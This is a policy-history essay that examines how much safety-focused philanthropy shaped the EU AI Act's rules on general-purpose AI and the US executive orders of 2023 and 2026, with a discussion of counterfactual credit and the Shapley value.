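Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, collected written comments from 18 governments and then added an Article 52a, which introduced the term "general purpose AI systems". The presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that putting such a system on the market "should not trigger any of the requirements". A company that used one for a regulated purpose under its own name, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider and took on the duties, while the original developer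 had none. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* both describe the article as an exclusion.

Almost four months after the institute's first paper, the draft had moved further from what the institute wanted. Google had more reason to be pleased. Williams reported in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, a New Statesman article of June 2022, that Google had asked for a separate legal category of "deployers" and offered to give them information, but would accept no further duties. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the Slovenian text had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers".

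The article may still have helped its opponents, because it gave general-purpose AI a definition and a place in the law. A government that wanted to cover such systems could now reverse one article instead of rethinking the whole scheme of intended purposes.

### The French reversal, six months before ChatGPT

France reversed it on 13 May 2022, when its presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If a general-purpose system could serve a high-risk use, its developer had to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation for ten years and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer also had to help other firms that built high-risk products on the system.

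Two groups were exempt, small and medium-sized firms and developers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than six months after the French draft, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the EU first decided to cover general-purpose AI, although many accounts say it does. Boine and Rolnick wrote that policymakers added the provisions after ChatGPT had exposed a gap in the law, and Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* tells much the same story. Both are right about the attention the subject received in 2023, but they date the start of the rules too late.

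For the American and British decisions, the strongest alternative explanation to donor influence is the alarm that followed ChatGPT. That alarm cannot explain the EU drafting in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. General-purpose AI was then a specialist subject, and a small group with a worked-out proposal had a better chance of being heard than it would have had a year later.

### Testing the institute's claim

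Jones (2022) announced "France backs major FLI position" in the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, published on 1 June. This literally means only that France and the institute agreed. But Jones added that the institute had wanted the change since the first draft and had held a workshop for parliamentary assistants "just prior to this development", which invites readers to see a connection.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* is the best text for checking the agreement. It dates from March 2022, two months before the French draft.

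| The institute's request | French draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of GPAI have duties of their own | Yes, if the system may serve a high-risk use | Mostly met |
| Rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity apply | Yes, for the systems covered | Mostly met |
| The other high-risk requirements apply as far as possible | Most do, but not record-keeping or human oversight | Mostly met |
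| Developers assess foreseeable misuse | Developers act once they learn of significant trends of misuse | Partly met |
| An outside body assesses the system before sale | Developers assess themselves | Failed |

The headline was fair, because France had accepted the institute's central point that developers should have duties but had rejected the outside check that would have made those duties harder to evade. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, similarly told Williams that the French text was a "welcome improvement" but objected to the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller firms.

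#### Two matches that mislead

The two closest textual matches are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. The institute and France defined general-purpose AI with the same list of functions: image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Both had taken the list, in the same order, from the Slovenian draft of November 2021, so the match does not show that France copied the institute.

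Both also numbered their new articles 4a, 4b and 4c. The Future of Life Institute used the numbers first, but its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), written in May before the French text came out, reports that France was considering moving Article 52a to 4a. The institute may therefore have learned the number from officials instead of supplying it. The content of the articles also differs. The institute's 4b required outside assessment, while France's 4c listed exceptions that the institute had never requested. The numbering is better evidence that the institute was well informed about unfinished drafts than that it wrote any of them.

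The workshop is unlikely to be the cause, because parliamentary assistants work for members of the European Parliament, and French officials in the Council wrote this text. A member of the institute's staff also co-wrote an opinion article for the news site Euractiv, but it appeared on 31 May, more than two weeks too late to have influenced the text.

#### France's own reasons

In a progress report of 16 May (Council of the EU, 2022), the French presidency said it wanted to divide the duties fairly along the supply chain so that the firms in it would compete on equal terms. It did not mention catastrophic risk, and the institute gave the subject little emphasis in its 2022 papers. There, the institute argued that European firms would otherwise carry the whole burden of making mainly American systems comply, and gave examples of biased and harmful output.

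The institute credited this argument to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, and pointed out that Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, had already suggested a version of the change in a draft committee opinion.

Many governments had also commented on Article 52a, according to the institute's May paper, and Williams describes a "backlash" against the Slovenian text. The presidency's job is to find a version that most governments can accept, so objections from other governments would have been reason enough to rewrite the article. Their comments could help show how much the institute mattered. Its role was probably small if several governments had asked for duties on developers before they heard from it, but if their comments repeated its arguments, it may have influenced the French text through them.

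The institute had asked for the change beforehand and clearly followed the drafting closely, so its claim passes a hoop test. It was also one of the few outside groups with legal wording ready when hardly anyone else cared about the issue. It probably helped get GPAI included for the first time, but there is no sign that the French text depended on it.

### Ethics groups with the same demand

Edwards had written a report on the AI Act for the donor-funded Ada Lovelace Institute, and she was the Future of Life Institute's partner for the workshop. The two philanthropic camps, which quarrelled bitterly elsewhere, were therefore pressing for the same change in Brussels, and in this case they worked together. In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which ten civil-society organisations called for duties on GPAI developers. According to Open Future's *Future of Life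 Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), the ten included the digital-rights groups EDRi and Access Now.

The best statement of the ethics groups' reasons is an April 2023 policy brief led by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, with colleagues including Timnit Gebru and Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz. More than 50 people signed it; Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* puts the number at 57. The signatories argued that general-purpose models had already caused harm in many areas and that firms further down the supply chain could not fix problems that developers had built in. They held that developers should be responsible for the data and design they chose.

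The brief and the Future of Life Institute both opposed letting developers escape obligations with a disclaimer that ruled out risky uses, as the French draft allowed. They differed over testing. The brief's signatories warned that narrow evaluation methods could turn into "a superficial checkbox exercise", and wanted civil society to help decide how to examine a model. The groups that safety funders supported were more inclined to see technical evaluation as central.

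The brief came eleven months after the French draft and recommended the Council's existing definition as a good model, so it cannot explain why the EU began to cover GPAI. It could have strengthened the Parliament's position, which members were still negotiating. As evidence, it mainly shows how little one can infer from a demand that developers of general-purpose AI have duties. Many people who wanted this were worried about discrimination and had never heard of effective altruism.

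### What ChatGPT changed

All the member states' governments approved the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but they had agreed on most of it earlier. The Czech presidency's September draft shows that it was already revising Article 4b that month (Council of the EU, 2022). The Council kept duties for GPAI that might end up in high-risk systems, but it left the Commission to adapt the requirements later through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation. Developers would therefore have had duties in principle, but they would not have known for some time what those duties were.

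The Parliament was much more demanding. In June 2023 it added Article 28b, which put duties directly into the law for "foundation models", large models that other firms adapt for their own products. The duties applied to the model itself, before anyone had built it into a product. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls this the first version to take full account of the new systems. It cites Kai Zenner, the head of Voss's office, who said the Parliament wanted to deal with the whole value chain, with more testing early on and more documentation for firms later in the chain.

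ChatGPT is a good explanation for this step. Within seven months of its release, the Parliament moved from a general class of systems to the particular kind of model behind the chatbot. The institute's earlier work may have made members readier to act, and its workshop was aimed at the right audience. But it would have been surprising if the Parliament had adopted a law on AI in June 2023 that didn't mention such models.

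### Companies and governments push back

The technology industry had opposed the rules since before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, told Williams that most firms would not use general-purpose AI for high-risk purposes and asked why they should meet all the requirements. She said that, by some estimates, compliance would cost €100,000 to €300,000 for a single AI product.

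Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes the response to the possible inclusion of GPAI as "a fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive". The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so this description is to be expected, but its counts of meetings are more informative. In 2023 companies and their associations accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI held by members of the Parliament, up from 56% in 2019–2022, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. No foundation or campaign group had access on that scale. The figures do not show what companies gained from this access, and companies lost on the main question of whether developers would have binding duties.

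Opponents of binding rules for foundation models came close to winning in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of these models should regulate themselves under codes of conduct, without penalties at first. Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain, which then held the Council presidency, among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach.

France had turned against the kind of duty that its own presidency had introduced eighteen months earlier. In May 2022 the duties would have fallen almost entirely on American companies, but by November 2023 France had Mistral, a start-up building foundation models in Paris, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's digital minister when the 2022 draft came out, had become an adviser to Mistral and was arguing against the rules.

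This reversal counts against the idea that the institute persuaded France to act as it did in 2022. If the institute had convinced French officials that such models were dangerous, the far more capable models of 2023 should have made them keener on regulation. A concern about which country's firms would pay explains both positions. The evidence is not decisive, because France spoke for 27 governments when it held the presidency in 2022 and signed only for itself in 2023.

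### The extra tier for systemic risk

Covering GPAI and singling out the most powerful models were separate steps, and the evidence for the second is quite different. No draft before the trilogues had a higher tier for the most powerful models. Negotiators were discussing one by 17 October 2023, when a Spanish note in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) referred to "very capable foundation models" and suggested that levies on them could help pay for a new AI Office. That was two weeks before Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, so neither can have given the negotiators the idea.

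The presidency set out the scheme in another note from the Council of the EU (2023) on 28 November. The law would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it had significant reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Developers of models with systemic risk would have nearly the same extra duties as in the final Act, and could show compliance by following a code of practice. The presidency assured governments that the proposals contained "only very limited obligations".

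The final deal set the compute threshold at 10²⁵, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour negotiating marathon. Biden had signed an order with the higher number four weeks before the Spanish note, so the European drafters may have started from the American figure. Negotiators also removed a separate duty to evaluate every general-purpose model and kept compulsory evaluation only for the upper tier. They kept the number of business users as one of the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model.

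#### Where the tier came from

Much of the scheme resembles earlier EU law. The Digital Services Act of 2022 already gave the largest online platforms extra duties to assess "systemic risks". The Digital Markets Act of the same year included a threshold of 10,000 business users in the EU in its test for "gatekeepers". Officials had just finished two laws with a special tier for the biggest firms, so they did not need a think tank to suggest a similar tier for AI.

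The bargaining also explains much of the outcome. The Parliament wanted strict duties for all foundation models, while France, Germany and Italy wanted no legally binding ones. Light duties for all models and heavier ones for a few of the largest gave each side something. Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's 2023 models were well below either threshold.

The Future of Life Institute can claim little credit for the tier, because it had asked for something else. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), which set out its proposals for the trilogue, called for the same obligations for all general-purpose systems. It warned that if the law split these systems into classes, developers might withhold a system from other firms to stay in the class with lighter obligations. The warning concerned a split between foundation models and other GPAI, not between stronger and weaker models, so the final law did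 not directly contradict it. But none of the paper's recommendations describes a tier based on computing power.

Their other requests had mixed results. The final law has one broad category that includes foundation models, as they had proposed, and a developer can no longer avoid its duties by forbidding high-risk uses. They got an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission, not the independent agency they seem to have wanted. The law does not require developers to check who their customers are or to have an outside body certify their models. The institute had been requesting outside certification since March 2022 and never came close to getting it.

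Computing power is the only part of the scheme without a precedent in those two digital laws, and the case for using it came largely from researchers supported by safety funders. It is therefore plausible that they influenced the tier, though they would have done so through published work and advice on a technical choice, without a visible campaign. Their influence is harder to confirm than the institute's because the drafts do not record who first suggested computing power to the negotiators.

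## What would have happened without the funding

Even if a note turned up naming the researcher who first suggested a compute threshold to the EU's negotiators, historians would not know whether the AI Act would have lacked one without that researcher. A company or a Commission official might have suggested the same thing a week later. Both the donors and their critics have made confident statements about counterfactual influence, although it depends on a history that nobody observed.

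### The claims of the funder and its critics

In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that Open Philanthropy's money had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of the year's most important developments. His examples ranged from a malaria vaccine to a Californian law on farm animals. He said that grantees had contributed to the Bletchley AI summit and Biden's executive order on AI, but did not mention the EU's AI Act.

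This is a claim about contribution, and it would be true if even one grantee gave officials one piece of advice that they used. RAND agrees that it sent recommendations to the White House.

Berger also made the bolder claim that, without the foundation's work, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help and policymakers would have been slower to act. This is true only if the experts needed funding to work on AI policy, no other donor, university or company would have paid them, and officials would have waited without them. The last condition is doubtful, because governments under pressure often act on whatever advice they can get. A shortage of experts might have made the policies worse, or just different, without delaying them.

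In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

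To explain the policies of 2023, Sacks would need to show that donors had paid for publicity on a large scale by then, that it changed what people feared, and that officials acted because of those fears. His evidence is not enough to show this. Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce the risks, so it includes much work that no voter ever heard of. Polls from before and after the campaigns would be a better test than a comparison of China and the United States, which differ in their media, governments and economies as well as in their philanthropy.

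Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another objection. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires discuss. A successful campaign about extinction should have made extinction people's main fear.

According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks as a whole had not grown much in 2023, so it does not seem to have suddenly started paying for a campaign either. Its grantees also disagree publicly. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, opposed Biden's export controls on chips, while several researchers at CSET supported them. But Sacks is right that donors paid for some of the alarm. Berger listed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which made headlines around the world, among the year's successes.

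Neither man is neutral. Berger had reason to claim results because he was reporting on money that Moskovitz and Tuna had given, but he also had reason to play down his foundation's influence because journalists had called it undue. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has long opposed regulating AI.

### Would somebody else have paid?

Campos and Schiff explain the problem of replacement with two imaginary researchers, Alice and Bob. If Alice receives a grant, its effect is the difference between how far the research advanced and how far it would have advanced without her grant. Bob might have received the money instead, or Alice might have found something better or worse to do. If ten other teams were working on the same question, one of them might have found her result anyway.

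Without the funding, another donor could have paid Alice, Bob could have written a similar proposal, or officials could have thought of the idea themselves. Any one of these might have been enough to produce much the same policy. If each had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, there would be only a one in eight chance that none of them happened. Such replacements are rarely perfect, though, and Bob's proposal might have been weaker than Alice's.

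People in the safety community have argued for years about whether OpenAI would have found other money without Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, which critics blame for speeding up AI development. Campos and Schiff, citing Moskovitz, present the counterargument that OpenAI would not have failed without the grant but would have raised money slightly earlier or from other people, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety.

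Open Philanthropy's original grant page, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), supports part of this reply. It describes three yearly payments of $10 million and a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. The foundation expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, not the money, and noted that OpenAI had significant funds from elsewhere. It wrote this before anybody blamed it for ChatGPT, so the page is better evidence than a later defence would be. Still, AI research depends partly on luck, and more money buys more attempts. A critic could accept that OpenAI would have survived without the grant and still think the grant brought its breakthroughs forward a little.

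Moskovitz plays down the effect of the OpenAI grant on the grounds that others would have provided the money. Berger says the foundation's wider work made a difference because almost nobody else was funding such work. They can both be right, since OpenAI had rich backers in 2017, when few foundations had any interest in AI policy. But it would be inconsistent to consider alternative funders only when the outcome is unwelcome.

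Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI also makes it less clear what "without the funding" means. If the grant hastened ChatGPT at all, Open Philanthropy helped to produce the main rival cause of the 2023 policies. Ministers might have faced the same chatbot with fewer advisers if only the policy grants had been missing, but ChatGPT might also have appeared at a different time if Open Philanthropy had not existed.

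The answer also depends on which donors we imagine removing. If Open Philanthropy alone had stayed out of AI, Musk and Buterin could still have paid for the Future of Life Institute. If no foundation had funded any work on AI, Europe would also have lost much of the ethics research that supported duties for developers of general-purpose AI. People who disagree about the effect of "the funding" may have different donors in mind.

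#### The donor that disappeared

One large safety funder, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, collapsed with his exchange in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy then took applications from grantees who had lost their funding and helped some of them. One safety donor could therefore partly replace another.

The policies of 2023 came without further giving from the Future Fund, so they cannot have depended on it, though people may still have used work it had already paid for. The case is a poor guide to a world without Open Philanthropy, which was there to fund some of the work the Future Fund had supported. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's Berger still saw little other philanthropic money for work on the catastrophic risks of AI. If Open Philanthropy had disappeared in, say, 2018, its grantees would have had far fewer funders to turn to.

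### Backup causes

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the invention of calculus as its example of overdetermination. Newton and Leibniz each invented it at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus, so neither made a difference by the usual test.

Pre-emption is a related problem, in which one cause produces a result that a backup would otherwise have produced. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without the charity, a government department would have spent $500,000 on nets, and it had no other use for that money. The charity provided all the nets, but half of them would have been bought anyway.

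Policies can have backups too. In the invented hospital case, the doctors' association that was about to propose nine-day reporting would have been one.

In cases of overdetermination, both causes were at work, so a patient researcher can usually find both. A backup that never had to act may leave no record, or only an unfinished draft on somebody's computer. Historians who rely on documents will therefore tend to miss backups and exaggerate how much depended on the people who acted first.

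The effect of a funded proposal also depends on the quality of the one officials would have used without it. Suppose officials adopt a reporting scheme from a think tank worried about catastrophe, and would otherwise have adopted a looser one drafted by a company's lawyers. Companies would have had to report either way, but the think tank's scheme makes them report more.

### Dividing the credit

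Suppose a clause needed a donor to pay for the research, a think tank to write the proposal and an official to accept it. Each can truthfully say that the clause would not exist without them, so if each is given full credit, the total is 300%. Annual reports can therefore each be accurate but, when read together, greatly overstate influence.

Sempere prefers to divide credit by the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. For each order in which the contributors could arrive one at a time, all the credit goes to the person whose arrival completes the result. A person's Shapley value is their average credit across all the orders. If three people are all necessary, the last to arrive always completes the result. Each person is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

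| Invented situation | Difference each one made | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| A donor, a think tank and an official are all necessary | 100% each | One third each |
| Either of two think tanks is enough alone | None | One half each |
| An official is necessary, and so is one of two think tanks | Official 100%, think tanks none | Official two thirds, think tanks one sixth each |

The shares always add up to the whole, so they are useful for dividing praise or blame, but they do not measure what would have happened otherwise. In the bottom row of the table, each think tank gets a sixth of the credit for a clause that would have existed without that think tank.

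The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead another 500,000 people in India to get vaccinated. Its share is 250,000 of those people if the Indian government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if the government counts as ten separate bodies. Similarly, a donor's one-third share of the credit for an American clause would fall to a fifth if the White House counted as three necessary offices instead of one official, even though the donor had done the same work.

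Whether Biden's order would have looked different without the funding depends on the difference the funding made, rather than its share of the credit. Effective altruists usually judge their own work by the difference it makes too. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Sempere quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who measures the good a person does by comparing the result with what would have happened anyway. Sempere warns that this can mislead people who work together. Twenty people might each join a project worth 100 because it would fail without them, when they could have produced 200 in total by doing twenty separate projects worth 10 each.

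### An example with numbers

If a provision had an 80% chance of adoption with the funded work, its chance without that work could have been almost anything. The table shows three invented possibilities, on the assumption that the funding could only help.

| Chance with funding | Chance without funding | Effect of the funding | If adopted, chance that it needed the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 10 points | 12.5% |
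| 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 70 points | 87.5% |

The last column shows the share of adoptions that depended on the donor. In 100 imagined histories with funding, officials adopt the provision in 80. If its chance without the money was 70%, it would have passed anyway in 70 of those 80. The other ten, or 12.5% of the 80, depended on the donor.

We can observe only what happened when the donors paid, which is that the government adopted the provision. That outcome had an 80% chance in every row, so seeing it gives no reason to prefer one row to another. A donor who cites the adoption as proof of a 70-point effect and an official who insists that it would have happened anyway are both assuming a figure for the chance of adoption without the funding.

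If the 80% is itself a guess, we may learn a little about it from adoption. A government that adopts a rule was probably fairly receptive to it, and a receptive government is more likely to have acted without outside help. A success can therefore raise the estimated chance that the government would have acted without the funding. Learning much more about that chance requires looking at other proposals, other governments or other times.

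### Proposals that failed

Safety funders and their grantees wanted a good deal that they did not get in 2023. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas of April 2023 are a convenient record, because he wrote them down before the White House announced an order. Four returned in Biden's order, weakened into reporting duties. The order's frontier AI rules contained nothing like the rest of his regulatory proposals, which included:

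- export controls on the models themselves
- security features built into chips
- an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety
- clearer liability for developers
- off switches for large computing clusters

Proposals for licences and a pause also failed. The funded researchers disagreed about how soon to demand licences. GovAI told the White House only that releasing frontier models "may require a license" in the future. Licensing also had a powerful supporter outside philanthropy in Sam Altman of OpenAI, who recommended it to the Senate in May 2023.

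These failures are good evidence that donors could not simply buy a policy, but they are weaker evidence about the provisions that succeeded. A president could hardly have created a licensing system without Congress, so licensing might have failed however persuasive its supporters were. The order's reporting duties may be the most that funded advisers could win, or they may be what cautious officials would have chosen without them, and the pattern of wins and losses would be the same in either case.

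A failed call for a ban can help a milder proposal, such as a reporting requirement, by making it look moderate. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect. Campos and Schiff note that it can also backfire, and that the public movement for AI safety was too small in those years to make much use of it.

Muehlhauser's list also included no new international agreements or institutions. He wrote that he had not yet seen a proposal for one that he expected to be both feasible and effective, and he preferred that the United States act first and then persuade others. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit seven weeks later. Muehlhauser was writing only for himself, and about American policy, but the omission makes it a little less likely that the summit began as a donors' plan.

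### Governments with few funded advisers

China is the clearest example of a government that acted without this network. Its binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed his order. A large state would have had reason to regulate chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared, with or without Open Philanthropy.

But the content of China's rules was very different. Chinese officials were mostly concerned with what chatbots said, and required providers to respect "core socialist values". The comparison suggests that ChatGPT was enough to produce some regulation, and that local politics and local experts determined what kind of regulation it was. It doesn't show what Washington would have done with other experts, because an American president doesn't have China's censorship system or its reasons for wanting one.

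Democracies would make better comparisons, but they did not act independently. Japan appears to have had far fewer advisers from this network than Britain, yet it set up an AI safety institute within months of Britain's. Its officials had already seen the British and American institutes, so if funded work helped to shape the British one, that work also affected Japan.

### Trump's order of June 2026

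The Trump administration, which disliked both Biden's order and the people who had supported it, offers a later comparison. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine frontier models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with this kind of testing.

The table sets the frontier AI rules in Biden's order beside those in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

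| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' role | Must report to the government | May take part if they wish |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Those that reach a threshold on classified tests of cyber ability |
| Main dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| What officials receive | Reports on the developers' own tests | The model, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |

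The immediate cause of the revised executive order seems to have been Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of a model called Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, itself a safety funder, argues more generally that capable enough models "force a government response whatever the politics". If that is right, governments would eventually have acted without any donors, which makes it harder to credit donors with the fact that governments acted at all.

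Philanthropic funding may have affected when governments acted. Mythos could break into computer networks by itself. Biden required reports on such dangers in 2023, even though no public model at the time could do anything comparable. The danger alone less easily explains why governments acted two and a half years before it was plain. One would expect such early action if people who had studied the subject early were advising governments.

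The dangers each order covers are also consistent with the funding having influenced the content of policy. Trump's order kept cyberattacks, which the security agencies would address without prompting from philanthropists, but left out the evasion of human control, a favourite subject of funded researchers. This difference is only suggestive, though, because a hostile administration might have dropped the safety movement's favourite topics on purpose.

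#### Why the case is not clean

The 2026 order doesn't show what the US government does without donors, because the funded work existed and Trump's administration was hostile to it.

Officials in 2026 already had a federal institute that tested models by agreement with the companies, and they could study Britain's experience. Trump's order gives NIST, the institute's parent agency, a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The word "frontier" also came from the debates of 2023.

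Donors were also still involved. Founders Pledge reports that the American, British and European testing bodies all depend on outside expertise for their basic work. The American institute had adopted one group's format for recording test results, and Founders Pledge gave that group $63,000. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, whose announcement apparently set off the order. Without any of the funding, a president confronted with Mythos might have had no testers, no agreements and no example to copy, and might have done nothing, or panicked and done far more.

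Companies also shaped the details. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. If lobbying could change the number of days that much in a few weeks, the content of such an order depends heavily on who is advising the White House at the time. This is some reason to think different advisers would have produced a different order in 2023.

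### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

Researchers had met these difficulties long before anyone lobbied about AI. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns of the 2000s. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and publicity, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Large businesses, environmental groups and former vice president Al Gore, whose climate film had won an Oscar, supported a carbon trading scheme, but the bill never reached the Senate floor.

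The two campaigns were similar enough that Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, an evaluator who studied only health care would have judged the strategy effective, while one who studied only carbon trading would have judged nearly the same strategy a failure. Many groups will claim to have been the decisive force behind any successful law, but Teles and Schmitt think no single organisation ever is.

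They advise foundations to judge a whole portfolio of grants over many years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor backs twenty proposals and raises each one's chance of adoption from 5% to 15%. On average, governments adopt three of the twenty and would have adopted one anyway. The donor has changed two laws, which is a good result, but nobody may ever be able to say which two. This approach can help a foundation decide whether to keep funding advocacy, but it doesn't help a voter who wants to know where a particular rule came from.

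Over a longer period, one can also see which policies last. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, while the British institute and the EU's rules outlasted the governments and negotiators that created them. Testing before release also continued in America, through voluntary agreements. Teles and Schmitt would count that durability as part of the result, because a law may have little lasting effect if a successor cancels it.

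They also suggest evaluating advocates instead of each act of advocacy. An organisation that keeps losing talented staff to more important jobs may be doing very well. By that standard CSET was a great success, since both its founding director and the head of its CyberAI project went to the White House, though its critics object to those same moves.

Other writers in the Stanford Social Innovation Review disagree and believe that evaluators can study advocacy rigorously. They may be right about whether a campaign reached officials or changed a text, but "trained judgment" seems a better description of estimating the missing number in the example above. In this case, nearly all the people with the best-trained judgment, such as grant-makers, former officials and think-tank directors, have a stake in the answer.

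### Who, what, when and whether

Claims about counterfactual influence become weaker as they require more knowledge of a history that never happened.

| Claim about the funding | What one would need to know | How well evidence can support it |
|---|---|---|
| It changed who carried out the policy | Which other qualified people were available | Fairly well |
| It changed what the policy said | Whether others would have supplied similar provisions | Moderately, for single clauses |
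| It changed when the government acted | How long officials would have waited | Poorly |
| It changed whether the government acted | How all the other pressures would have played out | Very poorly |

Claims about who would have done the work without the funding are the easiest to support, because the alternatives are few and partly known. For Britain's independent testers, for example, one can list the other candidates and estimate how long they would have needed to do the job.

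The case that funding changed what the policies said is stronger for unusual provisions. An uncommon phrase about deceptive models would probably have been missing without the people who wrote it, whereas many others could have proposed a duty to report safety tests. Even where the wording clearly came from funded work, different wording might have had much the same effect in practice.

It is harder to show that the funding changed when a policy was adopted, because there is usually no record of how long ministers would have waited without it. Historians can sometimes narrow the range of possible dates, for example by finding a deadline or an election that would have forced a decision.

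Judging whether a government would have acted at all without the funding requires guessing how it would have responded to the other pressures on it, including ChatGPT, the companies and rival governments, which would all still have been there. A claim that it would not have acted is much easier to reject than to support. The EU's law, for example, cannot have originated in the campaigns of 2023, because the Commission had proposed it two years earlier.

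Berger's bolder claim is about who was available and when governments acted, and the part about people is much stronger. Sacks is right only if donors created a public fear that would not otherwise have existed. That is a claim about whether something would have happened at all, on a far larger scale than any single policy.

### Influence and benefit

Evidence that donors changed a clause does not show that they improved it. People can agree about who influenced Biden's order while disagreeing about whether it protected the public or held back innovation. Even some people who share Open Philanthropy's fears about AI think its grant to OpenAI made matters worse, and they are among the grant's harshest critics.

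The benefits are unusually hard to measure. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental campaigners can count wildlife or test the water, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe have few such measures. If no catastrophe happens, the policy may have worked, or there may never have been much danger. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the safety community, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm.

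Muehlhauser warned in 2023 that his own proposals could do more harm than good, even if he was right about the dangers. A rule can also change very little. Companies may hand over reports that no official has the time or skill to read, and Founders Pledge worries that compulsory testing without better methods would produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Donors could then have had a large, well-documented influence on a policy that made nobody safer.
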